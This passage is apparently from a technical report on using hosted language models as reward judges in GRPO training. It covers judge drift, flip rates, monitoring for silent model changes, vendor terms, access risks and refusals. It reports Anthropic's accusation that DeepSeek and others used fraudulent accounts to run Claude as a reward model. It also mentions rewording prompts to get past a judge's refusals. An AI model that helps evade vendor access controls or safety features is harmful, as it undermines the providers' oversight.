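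When a vendor retires a snapshot, the trainer has to switch to another judge, whose standard may differ even if it comes from the same vendor. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini reached the same majority verdict on only 22 of 29 closely matched pairs of answers.

### Different verdicts from identical calls

A judge draws its words at random, so it can reach different verdicts on the same answers. A trainer can reduce this variation by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable word. Some variation remains because vendors process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects how the computer rounds its calculations, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). The rounding slightly changes the model's probabilities, which can change the verdict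 when two are almost equally probable.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each question. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. At the default temperature, it averaged 13.6% but varied widely between questions. The median was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, while eight of the 29 questions had flip rates above 20% with each judge. At temperature zero, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

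A single call matched the majority of 50 calls 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took a majority vote of about three calls, and reaching 95% took 11. These figures probably overstate the judge's randomness, because the experiment also shuffled the order of the answers between calls. A judge that always preferred the first answer would appear to change its verdict half the time, even with no randomness. The study is also small and used only closely matched pairs, although such pairs are more like the answers in a GRPO group.

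*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found similar variation in a larger test that ran each comparison ten times at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on the benchmark Arena-Hard and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Position bias does not explain this result, because reversing the order of the answers in a pilot study barely changed one judge's flip rate (2.86% and 2.89%).

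These flips had little effect on Gemini's overall ranking of ten models. Its top models were the same in all ten runs, because each model's result averaged hundreds of verdicts. The noisier Sonnet judges' top three or top five differed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

Open-weight judges also vary between repeated runs. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement. On JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges, the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5 reached 0.920 and 0.840, and the closed models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.891 and 0.978. The small open-weight Qwen3 8B was the most repeatable judge, at 0.979, but it changed 36.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, so a judge can consistently repeat the same mistake.

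Chauvin and colleagues cite work on software whose rounding doesn't depend on the batch size. A trainer who runs the judge on their own machines can install such software to reduce random variation, but a vendor's customer has to accept whatever the vendor uses.

### Evidence that served models change

Chen, Zaharia and Zou provided the best-known early evidence. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. Because the versions were openly different releases, the comparison shows what can happen when a provider points an alias to a new release, but not whether a fixed snapshot stays the same.

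Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes behind names that were supposed to stay fixed. They sent each service the single letter "x" and asked for one token, a word or part of a word, in reply. They also asked for the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens. These numbers vary a little between identical calls, so the method compares averages:

S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

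In laboratory tests, this method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year.

They monitored 189 endpoints (each one model offered by one provider) every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes. The table lists seven of the ten providers, with the total monitoring time across each provider's endpoints.

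| Provider | Endpoints | Years of monitoring | Suspected changes | Changes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0.0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The downloadable weights had not changed, but the companies hosting the models had apparently changed what they served. Nebius told the researchers that it makes changes regularly but would not discuss particular ones. An open-weight judge therefore stays the same only if the trainer runs it or can control how the host runs it. Otherwise, the trainer has the same problem as users of a closed model, except that the trainer can download the weights and stop using the host.

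The low count for closed models doesn't show that they are stable. The method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. The table of providers does not include Anthropic or Google. The monitoring could also miss smaller changes because its threshold is high.

Even for OpenAI, the monitoring time was short. If changes occur independently at a rate of 0.43 per endpoint per year, the chance of seeing none in 6.9 endpoint-years is e^(−0.43 × 6.9), or about 5%. The result is compatible with each endpoint changing every two or three years on average. Endpoints from one vendor can also change together, so 19 of them are weaker evidence than 19 independent ones.

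Facchini tested a single OpenAI snapshot, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, in September 2025 and again a year later, making 5,400 calls each time with identical prompts. In each call, the model read a start-up's pitch with a short profile of the founder and decided how much money to invest. This is not judging for reinforcement learning, but it also requires the model to rate a text. Facchini then compared, across the two runs, nine effects of the founder's name and university on the amount invested.

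Taken together, the nine effects had changed significantly (p = 0.005). The advantage of founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the advantage of French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. But no single effect had changed significantly in the stricter test, which treated founder names rather than calls as the independent units. The 2025 data also do not record which version the service reported, so their link to the snapshot depends on the saved code. Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or replaced the model.

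A closed model can also change within weeks. Facchini tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and again five weeks later, and its preference for elite universities had grown from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations. The increase remained significant in the stricter test. But Facchini measured the preference only twice, so it is unclear how much the model normally varies between runs.

A customer has little chance of confirming with the vendor whether a closed judge has changed. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine vendors gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they receive is the one described in its safety evaluation. The version name in a response is only the vendor's statement. Verification is possible, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from its content, which lets a user check later that the version is identical.

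### Which changes affect the policy

GRPO cancels a uniform change in a judge's strictness, and it cancels a change of scale too. If the new judge turns every old score r into a × r + b, where a is positive, then

new advantage = (a × r + b − a × mean − b) / (a × standard deviation) = old advantage

For example, the new judge might halve every score and add 2. The four bear stories that scored 3, 5, 6 and 8 would then score 3.5, 4.5, 5 and 6. Their mean would be 4.75 and their standard deviation about 0.90, so the advantages would still be −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39.

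Dr. GRPO, a variant described in *Checking the Checkers*, lacks this protection because it does not divide by the standard deviation. Halving the scores would halve its advantages, from −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5 to −1.25, −0.25, 0.25 and 1.25. A KL penalty of fixed strength would then count twice as much relative to the reward.

The scale's upper limit can also turn a harmless shift into a harmful one. If a new judge scores stories two points higher but can't go above 10, scores of 7, 8, 9 and 10 become 9, 10, 10 and 10. The three best stories now have the same advantage, 0.58, so the policy no longer learns to prefer one of them over another.

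A shift also matters if it applies to only some of the answers in a group. Suppose the new judge takes two points off stories with dialogue, and only the stories that scored 6 and 8 contain any. The scores become 3, 5, 4 and 6. The third story's advantage changes from 0.28 to −0.45, so training now makes that story less probable. In Facchini's results, the average investment fell by 4.7%, which by itself would not affect GRPO, but the effects of names and universities also shifted, which could change the order of the pitches.

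Vendors may also run two versions side by side for a while. If one is stricter, equally good stories scored in separate calls can receive different advantages. Scoring the whole group in one call avoids this problem.

### How much random flips cost

Random flips make the differences between answers look smaller. Suppose a pairwise judge reverses each verdict with probability e. An answer that should have win rate w keeps its wins with probability 1 − e and turns its losses into wins with probability e, so

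expected win rate = (1 − e) × w + e × (1 − w) = e + (1 − 2e) × w

The flip rate e is the same for every answer, so the gap between any two answers' expected win rates is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With eight stories and a flip rate of 10%, the best story's expected win rate falls from 1 to 0.9, and the worst story's rises from 0 to 0.1. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.8, and the gap between neighbours in the ranking from 0.143 to 0.114.

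The flips also add noise. If they are independent, the measured difference between two stories' win rates has a standard deviation of about 0.17. That is larger than the expected gap between neighbouring stories, so neighbours often swap places, but much smaller than the gap of 0.8 between the best and worst stories, which almost never swap.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, derives the same factor for answers marked right or wrong. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, which does not shrink by the same factor, so the factor does not cancel exactly, contrary to Hou's argument. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) takes this into account. If each mark flips with probability e, the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad ones by (1 − 2e)/σ, where σ is that standard deviation. When half the answers are good, σ is 0.5 with or without flips,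 so a flip rate of 10% lowers the gap from 2 to 1.6. Learning slows but still goes in the right direction. It stops at a flip rate of 50% and reverses above that.

Hou also tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. With 10% of the marks flipped at random, the policy kept 91% of its normal gain in one run and 106% in another. With 30% flipped, it kept 61% and 83% in a separate test partway through training. When the reward checked only the answer's format, the policy kept 30% and 16%. In this small experiment, a consistently wrong standard was much more harmful than random errors.

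Noise does more damage when the trainer uses the judge to pick a single winner. Hou had the same grader choose the best of 32 answers. When 10% of the grader's marks were flipped, the chosen answers achieved only 57% of the possible gain. This matters for trainers who select one checkpoint by its score or who train with DPO on only the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each prompt.

A trainer can correct for flips if the flip rates are known. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates them from a small set of answers with known labels. In one experiment on programming problems, the correction raised one small policy's accuracy from 9.01% to 10.50% and another's from 8.55% to 8.68%. If the judge later changes, the trainer has to estimate the rates again.

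Real flips happen mostly on close comparisons. In Ayyagari's test, on the items where Gemini gave more than one verdict, about 40% of its verdicts flipped. The same judge may therefore become noisier late in training, when the stories in a group are harder to tell apart.

### A judge that changes halfway through a run

Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps and uses groups of ten stories. For the first 500 steps, the judge gives stories with dialogue a 7 and all others a 6, so the policy learns to write dialogue. By step 500, eight of the ten stories in a typical group have dialogue. The vendor then changes the judge, which now gives stories with dialogue a 6.5 and all others an 8.

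| | Mean score | Advantage with dialogue | Advantage without dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 6.8 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| After the change | 6.8 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

The mean score stays at 6.8, so the reward curve shows nothing unusual at step 500. But every advantage has changed sign, and the policy begins to drop the dialogue it learned to write in the first half of the run. As it writes more stories without dialogue, the mean score rises toward 8, which looks to the trainer like steady progress.

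At step 1,000, the policy's behavior fits the new judge's scoring, with some behavior left over from training with the old one. The trainer might pick the last checkpoint because it has the highest score, but the old judge would have scored the one from step 500 higher. Comparisons with other runs are also unreliable. If a colleague tries a different learning rate after the judge changes, a difference that seems to come from the learning rate may come from the judge.

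If a judge instead becomes uniformly stricter, the mean score drops at once but training is unaffected. A trainer who watches only the mean score would stop this healthy run and miss the harmful change in the example above.

### Safeguards

The first safeguard is to call a dated snapshot instead of an alias and to record the version name returned with each response. The trainer should also keep the judging prompt and settings fixed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

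Before training, the trainer can save a set of answers and have the judge evaluate them several times to measure how much its verdicts vary by chance. Suppose the set contains 500 pairs of stories, each from a different prompt, and the trainer takes the majority of 11 verdicts on each pair as the reference. If a single new verdict differs from the reference 5% of the time, an unchanged judge will differ from the reference on about 25 of the 500 pairs each time it evaluates the set again.

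The trainer then has the judge evaluate the pairs again every 50 steps and stops if the judge disagrees with the reference verdicts on 40 or more. An unchanged judge would reach this threshold in about 0.3% of checks. If a change raised the disagreement rate to 10%, a check would detect it about 94% of the time. A run of 1,000 steps that compares all pairs within 32 groups of eight at each step takes 896,000 calls. The reference verdicts and 20 checks add 15,500 calls, or less than 2%.

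If the judge gives scores, the trainer can save whole groups of answers and compare their advantages. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) recalculates advantages under different graders and reports the share of answers whose advantage changes sign. In the dialogue example, this share would be 100% even though the mean score did not change. If the judge instead scored every answer one point lower, the share would be zero.

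The fixed set needs new stories as the policy changes. If the early stories contain no dialogue, rejudging them can't reveal that the judge has started to penalize dialogue. At each check, the trainer can add some of the policy's latest stories and use the judge's current majority verdicts on them as the reference for later checks.

A trainer can run cheaper tests between these checks. One is to track log probabilities. Another can be adapted from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for catching resellers who secretly substitute another model. The tester repeatedly asks the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, then compares how often it picks each option with a stored record from a trusted source. One test takes 250 calls and costs less than five cents. To check for judge drift, the trainer could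 compare against a record from the start of the run. A difference would show that something had changed, but not whether the judge now prefers different stories.

When a check fails, the trainer should pause the run and repeat the check to rule out chance. If it fails again, the safest response is to return to the checkpoint from the last successful check, which loses at most 50 steps. The trainer can then try to adjust the prompt until the new judge agrees with the reference verdicts, or switch to another judge. Training can also continue with the changed judge if its new preferences are acceptable, but scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

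The trainer should store every prompt, answer and verdict during the run, along with the date and the judge's reported version name. Anyone with these records can see which rewards the policy received. They can also repeat the updates if they have the original training code and settings.

A 2026 position paper, *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, proposes that ICML, a large machine learning conference, require similar records for publication when a paper's main claims depend on a vendor's model. This "drift-audit artifact" would contain a small set of test prompts, machine-readable details of the model and settings, and a script for rerunning the tests. The suggested tests check basic behaviour, such as whether the model still follows a required format or refuses certain requests. A judge could pass all of these and still rank stories differently than before, so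 papers that use a judge for training would also need to include a fixed set of judged answers.

None of these safeguards can bring back a judge that the vendor has changed or retired. Stored verdicts cover only the answers from the original run. If another researcher changes the learning rate, the policy will write different answers, and no one can find out how the old judge would have scored them. A reward model trained on the old verdicts can only estimate those scores. Facchini reports that OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in January 2027. Researchers who used this snapshot as a judge will then be able to share their records but not repeat their experiments with the same judge.

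## Whether the trainer may use a closed judge and can keep access to it

A trainer who calls a closed judge has to accept the vendor's terms of service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models, and all restrict who may have access. The trainer therefore has to check whether the terms allow training on a judge's verdicts, and plan for the judge becoming unavailable during a run.

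### The ban on competing models

The three bans cover slightly different conduct. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers forbids using "Output" to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid accessing the service to build a competing product, which includes training competing AI models. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using the service to develop models that compete with it.

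OpenAI has since replaced its agreement with a version dated 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents. The ban has probably changed little, since OpenAI's 2026 agreement for government customers keeps the old definition of output and the old exceptions, and its 2026 consumer terms also forbid using output to develop competing models.

Anthropic and Google restrict use of the service itself, while OpenAI restricts use of its output, so whether a ranking counts as output matters most under OpenAI's terms. OpenAI defines output as "output from the Services based on the Input", which is circular but broad. If a trainer sends GPT-4o eight lettered stories and receives the letters in order of quality, that list fits the definition as well as a story would. The definition has no minimum length and no exemption for scores.

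OpenAI bans any use of its models' output to develop a competing model, not just training the model to copy the output. On an ordinary reading, the ban covers changing a competing model's weights according to a judge's ranking, even though GRPO first turns the ranking into advantages and the policy is never trained on the ranking itself.

The objection is stronger against one phrase in Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, a help page on the company's terms. Its list of prohibited uses includes "Using Outputs as training targets for models". Read literally, this covers a reward model fitted to Claude's scores, because those scores are its training targets. It may not cover a policy trained with GRPO, which learns from its own answers and uses Claude's scores only to weight them.

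OpenAI and Anthropic assign their rights in a model's output to the customer, and Google does not claim ownership of it. But a customer can own a judge's verdicts and still have agreed not to use them for a competing model.

The word "compete" is the hardest to apply. OpenAI's and Google's terms don't define it, and neither company exempts research or models that their developers give away. Anthropic's help page gives examples of what customers may train (classifiers, summarisation tools and search tools) and what they may not (general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation). The same page prohibits training any AI model without written permission, which conflicts with the list of what is allowed, so a cautious trainer would ask for permission even for a model on that list.

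### Three models under the same terms

Applied to three kinds of model, the terms give these results:

| Model in training | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic model that answers questions about videos | Unclear | Probably needs permission | Unclear |
| Company's internal classifier | Allowed | On the allowed list, but may need permission | Probably allowed |
| Rival general assistant | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

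The academic model could resemble Shi and colleagues' video model, which was trained on a closed model's rankings. The vendor loses no customers to a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers describe in a paper and never sell. But closed general models also answer questions about videos, and if the researchers release the weights, another company could sell access to the model. If Claude did the ranking, the researchers would have another problem, because a model that writes free-form answers may count as one for open-ended text generation.

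Suppose a company trains a model to sort complaints by urgency and uses a closed judge to grade its decisions. OpenAI explicitly allows customers to use output for models that mainly categorise, classify or organise data, provided that they do not distribute these models or sell access to them. A company that later sells its classifier loses this exception, but it would breach OpenAI's ban on training competing models only if the classifier competed with one of OpenAI's products.

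A reward model resembles a classifier because it separates better answers from worse ones. A company could therefore argue that OpenAI's exception covers a reward model that it fits to GPT's labels and keeps to itself. If the company then uses the reward model to train a rival assistant, the assistant learns indirectly from OpenAI's output. The agreement leaves open whether the exception would also cover that training.

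A trainer would most clearly need the vendor's approval when building a general assistant, because it does the same job as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The trainer would need approval even if the closed model only graded answers.

OpenAI has a second exception, for customers who use output to tune OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. A trainer could therefore have one GPT model judge another without breaching the ban. This would make the trainer more dependent on OpenAI, because the trained model would also be closed and available only as long as OpenAI served it. Google also offers a tuning feature, which likewise solves the permission problem but increases the trainer's dependence on the vendor. Google may keep a customer's tuning data so that it can tune the model again when the supported models change.

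### Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek

Anthropic has publicly objected to the use of its model as a judge. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's exchanges, over 150,000 of them, included rubric-based grading tasks that "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning".

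Anthropic does not say how many of the exchanges were grading tasks, or whether DeepSeek used the verdicts live. Even if all 150,000 exchanges were grading tasks and each produced one score, that would be too few for a run like Lee and colleagues' direct RLAIF, which needed more than 900,000 scores. It would be nearly enough to fit a reward model, since Liu and colleagues trained their judges on about 164,000 scores. If each exchange instead ranked a whole group of responses, they could support a live run with 150,000 groups.

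The evidence comes from Anthropic, a party to the dispute that competes with all three developers. Anthropic says it identified them with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, and in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Just Security, a law and policy journal, also describes DeepSeek as having effectively used Claude as a reward model, but it does so in a discussion of Anthropic's findings, without reporting independent evidence.

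In its post, Anthropic alleges breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, though Fortune (2026) reported the accusation as a violation of "corporate law". Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the alleged conduct would have broken its rules even if nobody had trained a model on the verdicts. The case is therefore a poor guide for a university or company that pays for Claude through an ordinary account and wants to train a model with Claude's rankings. It does indicate that Anthropic regards grading for a competitor's reinforcement learning as a form of distillation.

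Anthropic says it is responding by building systems to detect distillation, sharing information with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, and tightening checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups. It also calls for coordinated action by industry and policymakers and uses the case to argue for controls on chip exports. It does not list a lawsuit among its responses, though one might have clarified whether training on a judge's verdicts breaches the terms.

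### How much a judge's verdicts give away

Anthropic argues for restricting distillation because it lets a competitor acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them. The argument is strongest for written answers, which a student model can copy. A ranking of eight answers conveys much less, about 15 bits of information, because it only picks one of 40,320 possible orders. A run with 100,000 such rankings would receive at most about 190 kilobytes of information, while 100,000 written answers of 1,000 tokens each would come to roughly 400 megabytes of text.

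Verdicts reveal little of the judge's knowledge, but they can still improve a competitor's model. Shi and colleagues' policy became more accurate at answering questions about videos, although GPT-4o only ranked its answers. Verdicts can also be valuable if the same information is expensive to get elsewhere. Lee and colleagues estimate that 150,000 human labels would cost about $100,000.

Anthropic's safety argument against illicit distillation applies less well to judging. Anthropic warns that models distilled this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A model trained to copy Claude's answers about chemistry might acquire the knowledge without the refusals. Training on a judge's preferences can instead make a model more harmless, as it did in Constitutional AI. The effect depends on the criteria the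 trainer puts in the judging prompt, and using Claude to grade working cyberattacks would raise the same concern that Anthropic describes.

Anthropic's commercial justification is that customers who train competing models are using its infrastructure and investment against it. The objection is that these customers pay for every judgement and own the results. The ban also affects companies unequally. Anthropic and Google can train their assistants on judgements from their own best models, as Bai and colleagues and Lee and colleagues did in their research, whereas a new competitor is not allowed to buy the same judgements at any published price. A vague ban can also discourage researchers from running experiments that the vendor might not mind.

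How much the ban restrains competition depends on how good the alternatives are. Trainers can avoid the closed vendors' terms by using an open-weight judge, and Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap widened, the ban would restrain competition more.

### How access can end

A trainer who complies with the terms can still lose access to the judge. Anthropic can end a customer's contract without giving a reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law prohibits it from serving that customer. It can also suspend access, sometimes with less than 30 days' notice, if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken the rules, if the service is under attack, or if serving the customer would become materially more expensive. It promises only reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension and accepts no liability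 for the consequences.

OpenAI's agreement protects the customer somewhat more. OpenAI can terminate it early if the customer fails to correct a material breach within 30 days or goes out of business. But it can suspend access for a violation, a legal requirement or a security emergency, without advance notice if necessary. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI must tell the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave. The customer has no right to keep using the old version.

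A customer with enough bargaining power can get stronger protection. OpenAI's addendum for government customers requires the government's consent before any material reduction in the service takes effect. Protection is much weaker for test versions, since OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) gives no warranty that beta and preview services will be available or uninterrupted. A new frontier model in preview may therefore be the least dependable judge available, even though it may also be the best.

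These events affect a run differently:

| Event | Effect on a five-day run that uses the judge directly |
|---|---|
| Termination with 30 days' notice | The run can finish, but later experiments need another judge |
| Immediate suspension | Training stops until access returns or the trainer changes judges |
| Retirement of a snapshot on an announced date | The run can finish if it ends before that date |
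| Redirect of the old name to a newer model | Training continues, but with a different judge |

Facchini reports the planned shutdown of gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in January 2027, which is an example of the third kind. A trainer could finish a short run with this model in December 2026, but a project of several months should start with another judge. A model can also return in a different form, as Claude Fable 5 did with its new safety filter. A trainer who paused a run to wait for such a model would have to test its verdicts again before resuming.

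Losing access to the judge during a run can cost more than the judging itself. At the example price of $0.003 per score, judging 800,000 answers costs $2,400. Renting eight GPUs at $2 an hour each costs $2,688 a week, even if they sit idle while the trainer waits for access. The trainer can limit the loss by saving checkpoints often and testing a replacement judge before the run begins.

A permitted run can also attract suspicion. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive requests that focus on a narrow capability, and a GRPO run fits this pattern because it may send hundreds of thousands of requests with identical instructions. Anthropic is also developing safeguards that make Claude's output less useful for illicit distillation, and says they should not harm legitimate customers. If a safeguard mistook a permitted run for illicit distillation and made the verdicts worse, the trainer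 might notice only by comparing them with saved verdicts. Describing the project to the vendor beforehand and getting written approval would reduce both risks.

### What the vendor can see

Every call sends the vendor a prompt and one or more of the policy's answers. Over a whole run, the vendor receives a detailed record of an unreleased model, including what its developer is training it to do and how quickly it is improving. In its accusation against MiniMax, for example, Anthropic says it detected the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and confirmed the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. It also says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers.

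The terms restrict what vendors may do with this information. Anthropic treats customers' inputs and outputs as confidential and may not train models on them. OpenAI uses them only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, unless the customer agrees to other uses. It deletes them within 30 days after a contract ends, with some exceptions, including content that breaks its restrictions, such as the ban on competing models. If OpenAI decided that a judging run had breached the ban, it could keep the policy's answers. It could also share information about them after cutting off the customer's access, if the law required this or if sharing were reasonably necessary to prevent harm.

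How Google uses customers' data depends on whether they pay and where they are. Google does not use prompts and responses from its paid service to improve its products. It does use those from its free service, and human reviewers may read them. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom get the paid service's data protection even when they pay nothing. A small laboratory elsewhere that used the free service to judge its policy's unreleased answers would be letting Google use those answers to improve its products.

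The hospital that wants to train on patients' conversations faces further conditions. OpenAI prohibits customers from sending health information protected under US law unless they have signed a separate healthcare agreement, and some of its services are unsuitable even then. Google prohibits customers from using its Gemini service in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. Grading replies during training is neither of these in the ordinary sense, but the hospital would use the grades to build a model that might be used for both.

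Restrictions can also apply to what the trainer publishes. Under Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, customers may use most preview models only for testing and may not disclose their output to third parties, though Google exempts some models on one of its platforms. A researcher whose judge is not exempt could not publish its verdicts, which other researchers would need in order to check the rewards.

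### Rate limits, prices and refusals

Vendors also limit how many requests or tokens a customer can send per minute. Suppose each training step has 32 groups of eight stories, and scoring a story uses 1,800 tokens, including the judge's reply. Each step then uses 460,800 tokens, which takes about 2.3 minutes at a limit of 200,000 tokens per minute, or 38 hours for 1,000 steps. Ranking each group in one call of 8,800 tokens reduces the total to about 23 hours.

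A trainer can't open more accounts to get around a usage limit. OpenAI prohibits customers from circumventing its limits, and Anthropic cites coordinated traffic across accounts as evidence against DeepSeek. The legitimate options are to ask for a higher limit, make fewer or shorter calls, or delay training.

Price changes are easier to plan for. Anthropic and Google give 30 days' notice on their pricing pages, and OpenAI gives 14. A five-day run that starts before an announcement will finish at the old price, but a longer project might not. If the price doubles halfway through 800,000 scores, the trainer must either change judges or pay $3,600 in total instead of $2,400.

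Refusals can distort the rewards. A judge may refuse to score an answer about overdoses or weapons, even though the trainer would use the score to make the policy safer. Suppose a group has eight answers, and the judge gives seven of them a 7 and refuses to score the last. If the training code records the refusal as 0, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, and the policy learns to avoid whatever caused the refusal, whether that was dangerous advice or a careful explanation of a safe dose.

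Leaving out the refused answer avoids this false penalty, but a harmful answer then goes unpenalized. If the trainer leaves out the whole group and the judge refuses on 2% of 100,000 prompts, the policy loses 2,000 groups, which are likely to come mostly from the sensitive subjects where the trainer most needs to correct it. Rewording the judging prompt may help if the judge has misunderstood the task, but Google forbids attempts to bypass its safety features. The trainer can instead send the whole group to an open-weight judge, which scores all eight answers by the same standard, and can also count refusals by subject.
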